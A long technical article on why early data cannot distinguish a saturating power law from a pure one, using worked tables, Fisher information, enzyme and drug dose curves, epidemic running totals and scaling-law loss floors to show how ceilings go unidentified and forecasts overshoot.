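# Telling a saturating power law from a pure power law before the curve levels off

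## The two growth laws and where they part

In a power law, y = a·t^k, one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. The variable t can stand for time, effort or computing power, y is whatever is growing, and a and k are constants. Every doubling of t multiplies y by 2^k, so the growth never stops. A saturating power law, y = a·t^k / (1 + μ·t^k), follows a power law at first, then slows and levels off below a maximum. The two can look alike on early data, so a forecaster who has only that data must decide which curve to extend.

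One pair of curves, with a = 1, k = 1 and μ = 0.001, shows the size of the problem. With these values, the power law is y = t.

| t | Power law, y = t | Saturating power law, y = t/(1 + 0.001t) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10 | 9.90 | 1% |
| 100 | 100 | 90.9 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 | a factor of 2 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 909 | a factor of 11 |

Over the first tenfold increase in t, the gap between the curves reaches 1%, which ordinary measurement error could easily hide. At t = 100, the saturating curve has grown about ninetyfold and is still within 9% of the pure power law, but it is at less than a tenth of its final level. Two rows further down the table, the pure power law has reached 10,000 and the saturating curve has almost stopped growing.

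### Reading the formulas

The saturation parameter μ sets when the curve bends. While μ·t^k is much smaller than 1, the denominator is close to 1 and the formula gives very nearly a power law. Once μ·t^k is much larger than 1, the 1 hardly matters and t^k cancels, leaving the constant a/μ. This is the ceiling, which the curve approaches but does not pass. The knee is the region in between where the slowdown becomes large. It sits around t = μ^(−1/k), where the curve is at half its ceiling. In the table, the knee is near t = 1,000 and the ceiling is also 1,000, but they coincide only because a and k are both 1.

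The pure power law is the special case of the saturating law in which μ is zero. It has no ceiling, and it has two constants to estimate instead of three. A value of μ means little on its own, because the length of the series also matters. With k = 1 and μ = 0.001, the knee lies far beyond the end of a series that stops at t = 10, but only slightly beyond the end of one that stops at t = 900.

People usually look for power laws on a log-log plot, a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes. Taking logarithms of y = a·t^k gives log y = log a + k·log t, a straight line with slope k. The saturating law gives a curve whose slope at any point is k/(1 + μ·t^k). For the curve in the table, the slope is 0.99 at t = 10, 0.91 at t = 100 and 0.5 at the knee. A drop in slope from 1 to 0.91 over a hundredfold increase in t is hard to see, especially when the points are scattered.

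Straightness over a limited range is thus weak evidence that growth will continue. For example, *Zipf and Heaps laws from dependency structures in component systems* (2018) examines the number of distinct components in a growing collection, such as the number of different words in a lengthening text. That number rises linearly at first, then seems to fit a power law well over a middle range, and finally saturates.

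### Fitting a curve and judging the fit

Real data never lie exactly on a curve. *Process Modeling*, a chapter of a statistics handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats each observation as the sum of a mathematical function and a random error, or noise, that averages zero. The constants in the function (here a, k and μ) are its parameters, and fitting means estimating them from data. Their true values are known only in simulations, where the researcher chooses them. The most common fitting method, least squares, picks the parameter values that minimize the sum of the squared differences between the data and the curve. The difference that remains at each point after fitting is called a residual.

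Suppose that growth follows the saturating curve in the table, and an analyst fits a power law to the first three points, t = 1, 10 and 100, without noise. A least-squares straight line on log-log axes gives roughly y = 1.01·t^0.98, which misses the three points by 1.3%, 2.6% and 1.3%. The fit removes most of the table's 9% gap because that gap was measured from a fixed power law, y = t, while the analyst can adjust a and k to match the data. With so few points, 5% noise would hide the remaining misfit.

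Those small misses are the in-sample error, the error on the data used for the fit. The out-of-sample error, on later data that the analyst held back or had not yet seen, is much larger here. The same fitted line predicts 878 at t = 1,000, where the true value is 500, and about 8,400 at t = 10,000, where the true value is 909. In the *Evaluating forecast accuracy* section of their forecasting textbook, Hyndman and Athanasopoulos say forecasts should be judged on new data because small residuals do not reliably indicate small forecast errors. A similar problem arises with power-law probability distributions. According to *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007), a least-squares fit does not show whether the data follow a power law at all.

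In-sample error also favours the longer formula automatically. Because the saturating law contains the pure one, its best least-squares fit to the same data cannot be worse, whether or not a ceiling exists. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) is an in-sample score that corrects for this. It equals twice the number of fitted parameters minus twice the log-likelihood, a measure of how well the model accounts for the data, and lower is better. Adding μ raises the AIC by 2 points, so the closer fit must lower it by more than 2 for the saturating law to score better. This penalty is small. In 1,000 simulated data sets, Sutherland, Hare and colleagues (2023), in *Practical advice on variable selection and reporting using Akaike information criterion*, found that adding a variable with no effect to the correct model still improved its AIC 12.8% of the time.

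When the data stop well before the curve begins to level off, the saturating law's third parameter has almost nothing to fit. After an experiment with automated rule discovery, Rovai (2026) wrote in *Saturating Scaling Laws for Equational Discovery* that in this case "the saturating fit becomes a re-parameterised power-law", meaning a power law with one more constant than it needs.

### One problem in three forms

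Growth can also be exponential, following y = b·e^(r·t), which doubles at regular intervals. The logistic curve is the exponential's counterpart with a ceiling. It is the most common of the S-shaped curves known as sigmoids, and forecasters have applied it to epidemics, populations and the spread of new technologies. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) starts from the logistic growth equation, dy/dt = r·y·(1 − y/L), where L is the ceiling. While y is much smaller than L, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is very nearly exponential.

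Solving that equation gives y = b·e^(r·t) / (1 + (b/L)·e^(r·t)). This is the saturating power law with e^(r·t) in place of t^k and b/L in place of μ, so a saturating power law plotted against the logarithm of t is exactly a logistic curve. Relabeling the rows of the opening table as times 0, 2.3, 4.6, 6.9 and 9.2 turns its two columns of values into an exponential and a logistic curve with r = 1.

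In machine learning, a model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, usually falls as developers add data, computing power or model size. The open question is whether it approaches zero or a floor above zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic law, written here as loss = F + A·x^(−α), where x is the resource and F is the floor. When F = 0, this is a pure falling power law.

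This too is the saturating power law, in reciprocal form. The reciprocal of a·t^k / (1 + μ·t^k) is μ/a + (1/a)·t^(−k), a falling power law with a floor of μ/a, the reciprocal of the ceiling. For the curve in the table, the floor is 0.001, so the values at t = 1, 10 and 100 are 1.001, 0.101 and 0.011. Without a floor, they would be 1, 0.1 and 0.01.

| Form | Without a limit | With a limit | Straight line, if there is no limit, on |
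|---|---|---|---|
| Power-law growth | a·t^k | a·t^k / (1 + μ·t^k) | two logarithmic axes |
| Exponential growth | b·e^(r·t) | b·e^(r·t) / (1 + (b/L)·e^(r·t)) | a logarithmic vertical axis only |
| Falling loss | A·x^(−α) | F + A·x^(−α) | two logarithmic axes |

Early data on power-law growth don't determine μ, so they don't determine the ceiling a/μ either. Sandberg and colleagues point out that early data on exponential growth contain plenty of information about the initial growth rate but very little about the final level L. Similarly, early data on a falling loss don't determine F.

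Converting between the forms preserves the curve exactly but changes how the errors are distributed. Errors that scatter evenly around y do not scatter evenly around 1/y, so least squares can give different answers depending on which form is fitted.

Getting the limit wrong also distorts the other constants. In the three-point example above, ignoring the ceiling lowered the exponent only from 1 to 0.98, but the error can be far larger with loss curves. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) reports that leaving out the floor can make the exponent too small by a factor of more than two. This happens because only the excess, loss minus F, makes a straight line on a log-log plot, so fitting a line to the raw loss amounts to assuming that F is zero.

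Fitting a formula that includes a floor does not establish the floor's true value. Ignatov (2026), in *A Differential Theory of Quality–Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection*, argues that a fitted floor is not a direct measurement of the error that would remain no matter how much of the resource was added. Sometimes the fitted floor is zero, as it was for some of the loss curves in *Broken neural scaling laws in materials science* (2026). A true power law would produce that result, but so could a floor too low to affect the observed range.

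### When a level arrives, or whether it does

Forecasters often ask when an epidemic will reach a certain number of cases, or how much computing power will bring a model's loss down to a target. The pure power law in the opening table reaches 100 at t = 100, 500 at t = 500 and 900 at t = 900. The saturating law reaches the same levels at t = 111, 1,000 and 9,000. It never reaches 1,000, which the pure law passes at t = 1,000.

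For any level Y below the ceiling, the saturating law gives t^k = Y/(a − μ·Y). The denominator approaches zero as Y nears the ceiling, so a modest error in μ can change the predicted date greatly. In the earlier example, the curve reaches 900 at t = 9,000 if μ is 0.001. That date falls to about 4,700 if μ is 0.0009 and rises to 90,000 if μ is 0.0011. If μ is 0.0012, the ceiling is 833 and the curve never reaches 900. An analyst with data up to t = 100 would need to know μ to within a few per cent to predict the date usefully, and would have to estimate it from a bend of a few per cent in the curve.

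How soon it becomes clear that a curve is levelling off depends on the form of growth. Suppose a quantity that doubles every year is now 1% below the exponential it started on. If the curve is logistic, it will reach half its ceiling in between six and seven years. A quantity on the power-law curve in the table, with the same 1% gap, will reach half its ceiling only when t is a hundred times as large. If t counts years and ten have passed, that will take another 990 years.

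Uncertainty grows with distance even when the forecaster has picked the right law. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) shows this for predictions of the loss of large training runs from small ones. Error in the exponent makes the forecast less certain as the target moves away from the data, and having to estimate the floor as well adds to the uncertainty. Assuming a ceiling is not automatically prudent either. Sandberg and colleagues warn that sigmoid forecasts typically put the turning point close to the present and leave the final level very uncertain. A forecaster who fits a logistic curve to early data may therefore predict a slowdown much too early, while extending an exponential may miss a real one.

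Both mistakes matter in practice. Hospitals and oil companies plan around turning points, and AI developers use the loss of small training runs to decide how to spend the budget for large ones. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has measured a trend in the length of tasks that models can complete, and the dispute over that trend involves the same choice of curve.

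## Why the saturation parameter disappears from short data

Three exact measurements are enough to find the ceiling of a saturating power law, even when the ceiling is far away. For the curve in the opening table, the reciprocals at t = 1, 10 and 100 are 1.001, 0.101 and 0.011. Each equals μ/a + (1/a)·t^(−k), so subtracting each from the one before it removes the constant μ/a and leaves 0.9 and 0.09. The ratio of these differences is 10, which equals 10^k, so k = 1. Substituting back gives a = 1 and μ = 0.001, so the ceiling, a/μ, is 1,000.

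Ordinary measurement error makes this calculation unreliable. If the value at t = 100 is measured 5% too low, the calculated ceiling is 583, and if it is measured 5% too high, the ceiling is about 2,800. At 10% too high, μ is negative, and the formula describes growth that rises increasingly above the power law and has no ceiling.

Statisticians call a parameter structurally identifiable if perfect, noise-free data would determine it, and practically identifiable if the noisy, finite data at hand are enough to estimate it with useful precision. The saturation parameter μ is structurally identifiable on any range of t, but not practically identifiable on a short one. Sandberg and colleagues point out that three noise-free values are also enough to determine a logistic curve, but they construct other sigmoids whose ceiling cannot be determined from early data even without noise.

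### The bend that a straight line cannot copy

Taking natural logarithms of the saturating law gives

log y = log a + k·log t − log(1 + μ·t^k).

The first two terms are the straight line of a pure power law, so only the third contains information about the ceiling. The size of that term depends on how far the data extend. If T is the time of the last observation, the saturation ratio s = μ·T^k measures how close the series has come to the knee. The last observation is at the knee when s = 1 and well before it when s is much smaller. The ceiling is 1 + 1/s times the curve's level at T, which is three times that level for s = 0.5 and eleven times for s = 0.1.

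For small x, log(1 + x) is close to x. With q = (t/T)^k, which rises to 1 at the last observation, μ·t^k equals s·q, and the equation becomes

log y ≈ log a + k·log t − s·q.

Suppose that t^k grows tenfold over the data, so that q runs from 0.1 to 1. A plot of q against log q curves gently upward. The least-squares straight line through this curve is 0.81 + 0.36·log q, which is too low by 0.12 at the start, too high by 0.07 midway and too low by 0.19 at the end.

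A power-law fit has two adjustable constants, so it can match that line exactly. Since log q = k·(log t − log T), the fit lowers the exponent from k to k·(1 − 0.36·s) and shifts the intercept to match. Only the third term's deviations from the line remain, and they contain all the usable information about μ. Their root-mean-square (RMS) size is 0.070·s, against 0.46·s for the whole third term. The line therefore accounts for about 98% of the third term's squared size, which is the quantity that matters in a least-squares fit.

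If t^k grows a thousandfold instead, q stays near zero for most of the series and rises only towards the end. A straight line fits that shape poorly. The residuals have an RMS of 0.140·s, and about 27% of the squared effect remains in them.

### How large the bend must be

The standard error of an estimate is the typical error that noise causes in it. For one coefficient in a least-squares fit, it equals the noise in a single point divided by √n and by the RMS size of the part of that coefficient's term that the other terms can't fit. If n points are spread evenly in log t, each with an independent relative error of typical size σ, the standard error of s is σ/(0.070·√n), or 14.3σ/√n, when t^k spans a factor of 10. It falls to 7.1σ/√n when t^k spans a factor of 1,000.

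With 30 points and 10% noise, those standard errors are 0.26 and 0.13. If the analyst requires an estimate two standard errors from zero, s must be at least about 0.52 or 0.26, respectively.

These figures are optimistic because log(1 + x) bends less than x. When s is not small, the true third term rises more slowly than s·q near the end of the series, so a straight line fits it better. The last column below avoids the approximation and gives the value of s at which the exact curve differs from its closest power law by as much, relative to the noise, as a two-standard-error effect.

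| Factor spanned by t^k | Standard error of s, in units of σ/√n | s needed with n = 30 and σ = 0.1, by the approximation | s needed, exact curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37.5 | 1.4 | no value is enough |
| 10 | 14.3 | 0.52 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 8.2 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 7.1 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

With 30 points and 10% noise over a tenfold range, an analyst can't detect saturation until the data reach the curve's knee. Over a threefold range, the same analyst can't detect it at all, because every saturating curve stays within an RMS distance of 1.1% of some power law. The values in the last column give only an even chance of detection, since noise will push the estimate below two standard errors about half the time. The ranges are in t^k, so if k = 0.5, a tenfold range requires a hundredfold range of t.

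The AIC is less strict. When the noise level is known, its two-point penalty for the extra parameter means that it favors the three-parameter model once the estimate of μ is more than about 1.4 standard errors from zero, in either direction. It can therefore select a negative μ as easily as a positive one. Rovai obtained a negative value in one run of the rule-discovery experiment, and the explanation offered was that the third parameter was absorbing "curvature slack" and was not evidence of saturation.

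### What the hidden bend does to a forecast

The apparent exponent is the slope you get by fitting a pure power law to a curve that already bends slightly. To a first approximation, it is lower than k by a fraction 0.36s when t^k spans a factor of 10, and by 0.09s when t^k spans a factor of 1,000. At s = 0.1, the apparent exponent is about 3.6% too low in the first case and 0.9% in the second, which nobody would notice without already knowing the true exponent.

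The forecast is affected much more. With k = 1, s = 0.5 and a tenfold range ending at T, a power law fitted to the noise-free curve has an apparent exponent of 0.85. Extended to 10T, it predicts 7.6 times the present level. The true curve reaches only 2.5 times that level, so the forecast is three times the true value.

The next table repeats that calculation for other values of s, again with k = 1 and no noise. It uses the exact curve, so the exponents fall slightly less than the first approximation implies.

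| s at the last observation | Fall in exponent, tenfold range | Overshoot at 10T, tenfold range | Fall in exponent, thousandfold range | Overshoot at 10T, thousandfold range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.4% | 1.7 times | 0.9% | 1.9 times |
| 0.25 | 8.1% | 2.4 times | 2.1% | 3.0 times |
| 0.5 | 15% | 3.0 times | 3.9% | 4.5 times |
| 1 | 25% | 3.4 times | 7.1% | 6.5 times |

A longer history makes the overshoot worse at any given s, because the early points hold the apparent exponent close to its true early value and the forecast reflects less of the recent slowdown. But a longer history also makes the bend detectable at a smaller s. With 30 points and 10% noise, the analyst has an even chance of detecting it at s = 1.0 on the tenfold range and at s = 0.30 on the thousandfold range. An analyst who misses the bend at those values overshoots by nearly the same factor at 10T on both ranges,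 3.4 and 3.3 respectively.

### The flat valley in the error surface

Changes in a and k can hide the effect of μ, and the Fisher information matrix measures how completely they do so. Its entry for each pair of parameters is the product of the rates at which a predicted value changes with the two parameters, summed over all the data points, with predicted values measured in units of the noise. *Information geometry of multiparameter models* (Quinn, Abbott and colleagues, 2021) describes the matrix as a way to measure the distance between parameter values in standard deviations. Two sets of values are close together if they would be hard to tell apart using noisy data.

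Each eigenvector of the matrix is a combination of parameter changes, and its eigenvalue measures how strongly the predictions respond to that combination. Physicists call a combination with a large eigenvalue stiff and one with a small eigenvalue sloppy. If an eigenvalue is exactly zero, some combination of changes leaves every prediction the same to first order, which is the usual sign of a structurally unidentifiable parameter. The smallest eigenvalue for the saturating power law is never exactly zero, but it is close to zero on short data.

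Over a tenfold range with s near zero, the errors in the estimates of s and k have a correlation of 0.96. A fit that overestimates s almost always overestimates k too, and the two errors nearly cancel. With a adjusted to fit, a curve with k = 1 and s = 0.5 differs from one with k = 0.85 and s = 0 by only 2.4% RMS over the observed range, even though the first will level off at three times its present height and the second will grow forever. Over a thousandfold range, the correlation between the errors drops to 0.79.

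In a plot of the fitting error for every combination of parameters, the same effect appears as a long valley with an almost flat floor. Sandberg and colleagues drew such a plot for a slightly noisy logistic curve, with the final level and the time of the turning point as its axes. At first, a large region of the plot fits about equally well. As data arrive, the region narrows to a trench and then closes around one point. Profile likelihood explores such a valley by fixing the doubtful parameter at a series of values and refitting the others each time. Sandberg and colleagues also cite work by Daly and colleagues on a sigmoid growth model, in which the sensitivities swap at the turning point, so later observations determine the ceiling but not the growth rate.

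How information accumulates shows which kind of unidentifiability is present. In *Diagnosing parameter unidentifiability in stochastic dynamics with an application to flocking models*, Kurita and Kori (2026) simulated groups of moving animals and tracked the smallest eigenvalue of a closely related matrix, the Hessian, as each simulation ran. When the parameters were identifiable, the eigenvalue grew in proportion to the length of the record. When they were structurally unidentifiable, it stopped growing, so further observation did not help. They class a parameter as practically unidentifiable if the eigenvalue grows steadily but so slowly that a precise estimate would require a prohibitively long record.

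The saturation parameter fits this last description when new points fall within the same tenfold range. Each point adds only about a forty-fourth of the information about s that it would add if a and k were already known. Kurita and Kori also found a flocking model whose parameters became impossible to separate as the group approached orderly motion, although none was redundant in the equations. Similarly, a growth curve has the same equation above and below the knee, but μ becomes measurable only when the data get near the knee.

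### A simpler model at the edge

Suppose a researcher plans to measure y at 30 fixed times. Each choice of a, k and μ gives 30 predicted values, which are the coordinates of a point in a 30-dimensional space. The points for all possible choices form a surface, which Quinn and colleagues call the model manifold. Least-squares fitting finds the point on this surface nearest to the data. The surface has edges where a parameter or a combination of parameters reaches a limit, and each edge is a simpler model with fewer parameters. Quinn and colleagues' best-known examples come from physics, where removing quantum effects or relativity from a twentieth-century theory gives a nineteenth-century theory with one fewer constant of nature.

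If μ cannot be negative, the pure power laws form one edge of the saturating family, at μ = 0. At the opposite extreme, s is so large that every observation lies beyond the knee, and the curve is a flat line at the ceiling. When the range is short, every saturating curve between these extremes lies close to some pure power law. For a tenfold range of t^k, the RMS distance from a saturating curve to the closest power law peaks at only 4.7%, at about s = 3.2. With 30 points and 10% noise, that is 2.6 standard errors, so even the most favourable saturating curve would be barely distinguishable from a power law.

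*Effective Theory Building and Manifold Learning* (2024) credits Transtrum and Qiu with a procedure, published in 2014, that uses such edges to simplify models. Transtrum (2016), in *Manifold boundaries give "gray-box" approximations of complex models*, sets it out in four steps:

1. Calculate the Fisher information matrix at a rough estimate of the parameters and find the combination with the smallest eigenvalue.
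2. Change the parameters along that combination, correcting the direction on the way, until the smallest eigenvalue approaches zero.
3. Work out which parameters are heading for zero or infinity, and take that limit in the equations. The result is a model with one parameter fewer.
4. Adjust the remaining parameters so that the simpler model matches the original as closely as possible.

On a saturating power law with small s, the procedure would lower s and k together, adjusting a to compensate, until μ reached zero. The limit is y = a·t^k, where k equals the apparent exponent. This explains Rovai's remark that on short data the saturating fit becomes a re-parameterised power law. *Comparing analytic and data-driven approaches to parameter identifiability* (2024) describes using the procedure repeatedly in power systems research to remove practically unidentifiable parameters one at a time.

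The result does not depend much on the starting estimate. Transtrum explains that fits to noisy data can produce very different parameter values, but these values give nearby points on the surface and lead to the same sequence of edges. For growth curves, two analysts with very different estimates of the ceiling can therefore still agree on the power law that describes the data so far.

Fitting algorithms also get stuck near the boundary of the model manifold, where the predictions hardly respond to the parameters, according to *Why are nonlinear fits so challenging?* (2009). *The geometry of nonlinear least squares with applications to sloppy models* (2010) recommends safeguards, including prior limits on the parameters, because a search on a thin surface reaches the boundary very quickly. An absurdly high fitted ceiling is often a sign that the search has run along the flat valley towards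 μ = 0. In that case, the fitted value depends mainly on where the search stopped.

### The same problem in enzymes and drugs

Biochemists met this problem in the Michaelis–Menten formula, which gives the speed of an enzyme-driven reaction as V·S/(K + S). Here V is the maximum speed, K is a constant, and S is the concentration of the substrate, the chemical the enzyme acts on. Dividing the numerator and denominator by K gives the saturating power law with k = 1, a = V/K and μ = 1/K. The speed is proportional to S at low concentrations and levels off at V at high ones.

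*Analysis of sloppiness in model simulations* (Monsalve-Bravo, Lawson and colleagues, 2022) uses this formula to generate two sets of five measurements with 25% measurement error. The set from low concentrations, before any visible saturation, determined only the ratio V/K. The set from beyond the saturation point determined only V and gave no information about K. In both cases, the best-fitting value of K was far from the true one. The two sets lie at the two edges described above, the sloping line and the flat one. Because k is fixed at 1 in this formula, the low-concentration result also shows that knowing the exponent is not enough to determine the ceiling.

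The Michaelis–Menten formula is itself an edge of a larger model. *Bridging Mechanistic and Phenomenological Models of Complex Biological Systems* (Transtrum and Qiu, 2015) starts from the full equations for enzyme and substrate, which have three rate constants: one for binding, one for separation and one for making the product. Sending the first two to infinity together, so that only their ratio matters, gives the Michaelis–Menten formula. Near that edge the Fisher information matrix was nearly singular, with its smallest eigenvalue close to zero. The system simplifies again at lower concentrations. *The Michaelis-Menten reaction at low substrate concentrations* (Eilertsen, Schnell and Walcher, 2024) proves that a linear system approximates the full reaction accurately when the initial substrate concentration is far below a ratio of two rate constants. This condition corresponds to s being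 far below 1. It restricts only the concentrations used, so the enzyme's real capacity may be anything.

In pharmacology, the same formula relates a drug's dose to its effect, and side effects often stop researchers from raising the dose until the effect levels off. In *Estimating potency for the Emax-model without attaining maximal effects*, Schoemaker, van Gerven and Cohen (1998) ran eight simulations in which they cut the curve short to various degrees. Estimates of the maximum effect and of the dose that produces half of it could be extremely imprecise. Estimates of the curve's initial slope, which is the maximum effect divided by that dose, were always much more precise. They therefore proposed comparing drugs by this slope, and with it they found a fourteen-fold difference in potency between two sedatives in real data.

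If the formula is written in terms of the maximum effect and the half-maximum dose, data without saturation drive both towards infinity, which no fitting program can report. *Alternative parameterisations of saturable (Emax) models allowing for nesting of non-saturable models* (Groth, 2008) replaces them with a curvature parameter equal to one over the half-maximum dose. This parameter can go to zero, which leaves a power function. The parameter μ works in the same way, which makes it convenient to estimate. An estimate of μ = 0.0002 ± 0.0005 is easy to interpret, while the equivalent interval for the ceiling has no upper limit.

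Aletti, Flournoy and colleagues (2025), in *Maximum likelihood estimation under the Emax model*, showed that a fit can fail because of the data, not the software. Their curves have k = 1 and an unknown starting level, and can come arbitrarily close to a straight line. If a straight line fits better than every curve in the family, no best-fitting curve exists, because some curve with a higher ceiling always fits slightly better. This can happen with any choice of doses, but it is less likely with more observations or less noise.

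### What makes μ recoverable

Following the growth for longer is by far the most effective remedy because it increases the signal itself. With k = 1, doubling T doubles s. A series that ends at s = 0.1 after a tenfold range would end at s = 1 if T were increased another tenfold, well above the 0.36 needed for detection with 30 points and 10% noise over a hundredfold range. Within the original range, detecting s = 0.1 with the same noise takes about 970 points. Halving the noise helps as much as quadrupling the number of points, because the two affect detection only through σ/√n.

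Adding earlier observations leaves s unchanged but helps determine k more precisely, so less of the bend can be mistaken for a lower exponent. Detecting s = 0.1 takes about 220 points when t^k spans a factor of 1,000. If the number of points stays the same, widening the span to a factor of 10,000 lowers the standard error only from 7.1σ/√n to 6.9σ/√n. Widening it to a factor of 1,000,000 raises the error to 7.2σ/√n, because too few points are left near the end, where the bend is. Earlier observations help only if growth followed the same law then.

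If theory or other trajectories supply the exponent k, the standard error of the saturation parameter over a tenfold range falls from 14.3σ/√n to 4.0σ/√n. If a is also known, it falls to 2.2σ/√n.

Experimenters can also gain precision by choosing where to measure. For estimating s alone over a tenfold range, the best plan puts half the measurements where t^k is 39% of its final value and divides the rest between the two ends. This cuts the standard error to 8.3σ/√n. Aletti and colleagues give the corresponding plan for estimating all three constants of their dose curve, with a third of the measurements at the lowest dose, a third at the highest and a third at a calculated dose in between. Neither plan lets the experimenter check whether the formula is right, because both use only three measurement points. The plans also don't help someone studying a historical record, who cannot choose the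 points.

The formula matters because a curve can bend for other reasons. Suppose growth is exactly proportional to elapsed time but began slightly later than the analyst's time zero. On log-log axes the line is too steep at first and flattens later, just as a saturating curve does. For a series that runs from T/10 to T, an unnoticed delay of 1% of T produces about as much curvature as s = 0.1. More points would make the analyst more confident in a ceiling that does not exist. Sandberg and colleagues give a related warning that if early data carry little information about the final level, fitting a family of curves whose final level is easy to calculate yields only "spurious certainty".

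### Running totals and their shared errors

The standard errors above assume that each point has an independent error. Many growth series break this assumption because they are running totals, such as the cases in an epidemic so far or, in Rovai's study, the rules discovered so far. An unusually high count in one month raises the total for that month and every month after it.

If every month's count has an independent error of the same size, the errors in two running totals are correlated because the later total includes the earlier one. The correlation equals the square root of the ratio of the earlier date to the later date. It is 0.99 between months 59 and 60, 0.71 between months 30 and 60, and still 0.32 between months 6 and 60. If 30 totals are spread evenly in log t over a tenfold range and rescaled so that their errors are equally large, they determine the average level of the curve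 about as well as 1.4 independent readings would. Recording the totals more often barely changes the figure of 1.4.

Shared errors also make the data look more precise than they are. The points drift smoothly to one side of the true curve instead of scattering around it, and this drift is easily mistaken for a bend. A least-squares fit that treats the points as independent will have small residuals and give a narrow interval for μ.

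King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, measured the effect in simulated epidemics. They generated 500 outbreaks of 39 weeks at each of three noise levels, then fitted the same model to the weekly counts and to the running totals to estimate how many people each case infects at the start. Both kinds of data gave roughly correct estimates on average, but the 99% confidence intervals from the running totals contained the true value only about 25% of the time. The fits to the running totals also greatly underestimated the measurement noise.

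Published estimates from the West African Ebola epidemic show the same pattern. *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* (Chretien, Riley and George, 2015) compared 16 estimates of that infection number for individual countries. The typical interval was about 85% narrower in the 11 models that used running totals than in the five that used separate counts. The comparison is small and the models differed in other ways, but the difference is in the same direction as in the simulations.

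King and colleagues advise fitting the counts for single periods, never the accumulated counts. For a saturating power law, this has the added benefit that saturation lowers the growth rate more than the total. The growth rate at time t is a·k·t^(k−1) / (1 + μ·t^k)², so its logarithm contains the bending term twice. At the knee, the total is half of what the pure power law predicts, and the growth rate is a quarter of what it predicts. With equal relative noise, fitting the growth rate would therefore give a standard error for s half as large as fitting the total. Single-period counts are noisier than totals, which cancels some or all of that advantage, but the resulting interval reflects the actual noise.

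## Simulated curves with a known ceiling

In a simulation, the experimenter chooses the ceiling, hides the later part of the curve and checks what a fit to the early part recovers. Simulations can also test the standard-error formula's assumption that the analyst is fitting the right kind of curve.

### Growth with no trace of its limit

Sandberg and colleagues write the growth equation as y' = k·H(y)·y, where y' is the growth rate of y and k is the initial growth rate relative to y, not the exponent of a power law. The damping function H starts at 1 and falls to 0 as y approaches the ceiling L. Setting H = 1 − y/L gives the logistic curve. Its damping begins as soon as y starts to grow, so every early observation depends slightly on L.

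They then try H = min(1, 2 − 2y/L). While y is below L/2, H equals 1 and the equation reduces to y' = k·y, which does not contain L. Curves with ceilings of 1 and 5 that start at the same level are therefore the same exponential until y reaches 0.5. Even infinitely many noise-free observations below that level would not distinguish them, so L is structurally unidentifiable from early data. The growth rate k·H·y also peaks at y = L/2, where the damping begins, so growth is fastest when the first sign of a limit appears.

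The same construction works for power laws. With this H, the equation y' = (k/t)·H(y)·y gives an exact power law up to half the ceiling and then a slowdown, so no test on the data below that point could reveal the ceiling.

Data that run up to the turning point, where growth is fastest, may still not determine the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues plot four curves that are identical up to a turning point at y = 0.5. After that, H falls linearly with a slope of −1, −1.5, −2 or −3, which gives ceilings of 1, 0.83, 0.75 and 0.67. A forecaster who doubles the level at the turning point, as the logistic curve implies, would predict the ceiling correctly only for the first curve.

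Some real limits have no effect until growth reaches a threshold, so a damping function with a sharp corner can be realistic. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* (Browning and Simpson, 2022) studies models of tumour spheroids, which are small balls of tumour cells grown in a laboratory. In one of these, the Greenspan model, growth slows because nutrients no longer reach the centre. A small spheroid has no starved region, so it grows exactly exponentially at first.

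Sandberg and colleagues give a second example, a simulated epidemic in a population split into two groups, with 10% of the people in one and 90% in the other. They chose two settings for the groups' immunity and incubation periods that produced matching case counts for 18 days and very different ones afterwards. Any forecast from the first 18 days would rightly have been the same in both cases. These examples prove that early data can contain no information about the ceiling, but they don't show that this is common. Someone who knows that the limiting factor acts from the start, as it does when an enzyme's capacity fills up, can rule such curves out.

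### Forecasting again as the data arrive

In another simulation, Sandberg and colleagues generated an epidemic person by person, without using a logistic equation, and fitted logistic curves to the running total of cases at successive dates. Until the real turning point, at around time 20, the estimated one stayed close to the date of each forecast, so a forecaster who refitted the curve regularly would have kept predicting that the epidemic was about to slow down.

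The estimated ceiling, L, has a matching bias, as Sandberg and colleagues note that early estimates tend towards twice the current level. A logistic curve reaches its turning point at half its ceiling, so this is equivalent to estimating that the turning point is today. Both estimates then move as new data are added.

The epidemic was a single simulation. In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, Debecker and Modis ran about 35,000 fits to simulated logistic data. They tabulated the uncertainty in the ceiling, growth rate and turning point by the noise in the data and the length of the record, so a forecaster can look up the likely error before fitting anything. The tables don't include the error from choosing the wrong formula, because they apply only when the curve is logistic.

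That second error is hard to avoid by looking at the fit. Meade and Islam (1998), in *Technological Forecasting*, collected 29 formulas recommended in the literature for forecasting the spread of technologies and sorted them into three classes by the timing of the turning point. When they simulated series from known formulas, they found it easier to identify a class of possible formulas than the best one, and concluded that "measures of fit alone give inadequate guidance for model identification". Averaging the forecasts of several formulas tended to beat the individual forecasts.

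Estimated ceilings can still be useful for forecasting. Meade and Islam's later review, *Forecasting the Diffusion of Innovations* (2001), concludes that forecasts based on a fixed saturation level estimated from the data are hard to beat. This can be true even when the estimated ceiling is wrong, because the curve may still track the next few observations well.

### Profile likelihood

The likelihood of a set of parameter values is the probability, or probability density, of the observed data under those values. To find the profile likelihood of the ceiling, an analyst fixes the ceiling at a series of trial values, refits the other parameters each time and plots how much worse each fit is than the best one. If the fit gets worse on both sides of the best value, the data determine the ceiling. If the plot stays flat as the ceiling rises towards infinity, the data place no upper limit on the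 ceiling.

The usual cut-off is 1.92 below the maximum log-likelihood, and trial values with a log-likelihood above it form an approximate 95% confidence interval. For normally distributed errors with known standard deviation σ, the drop in log-likelihood is the increase in the sum of squared residuals divided by 2σ².

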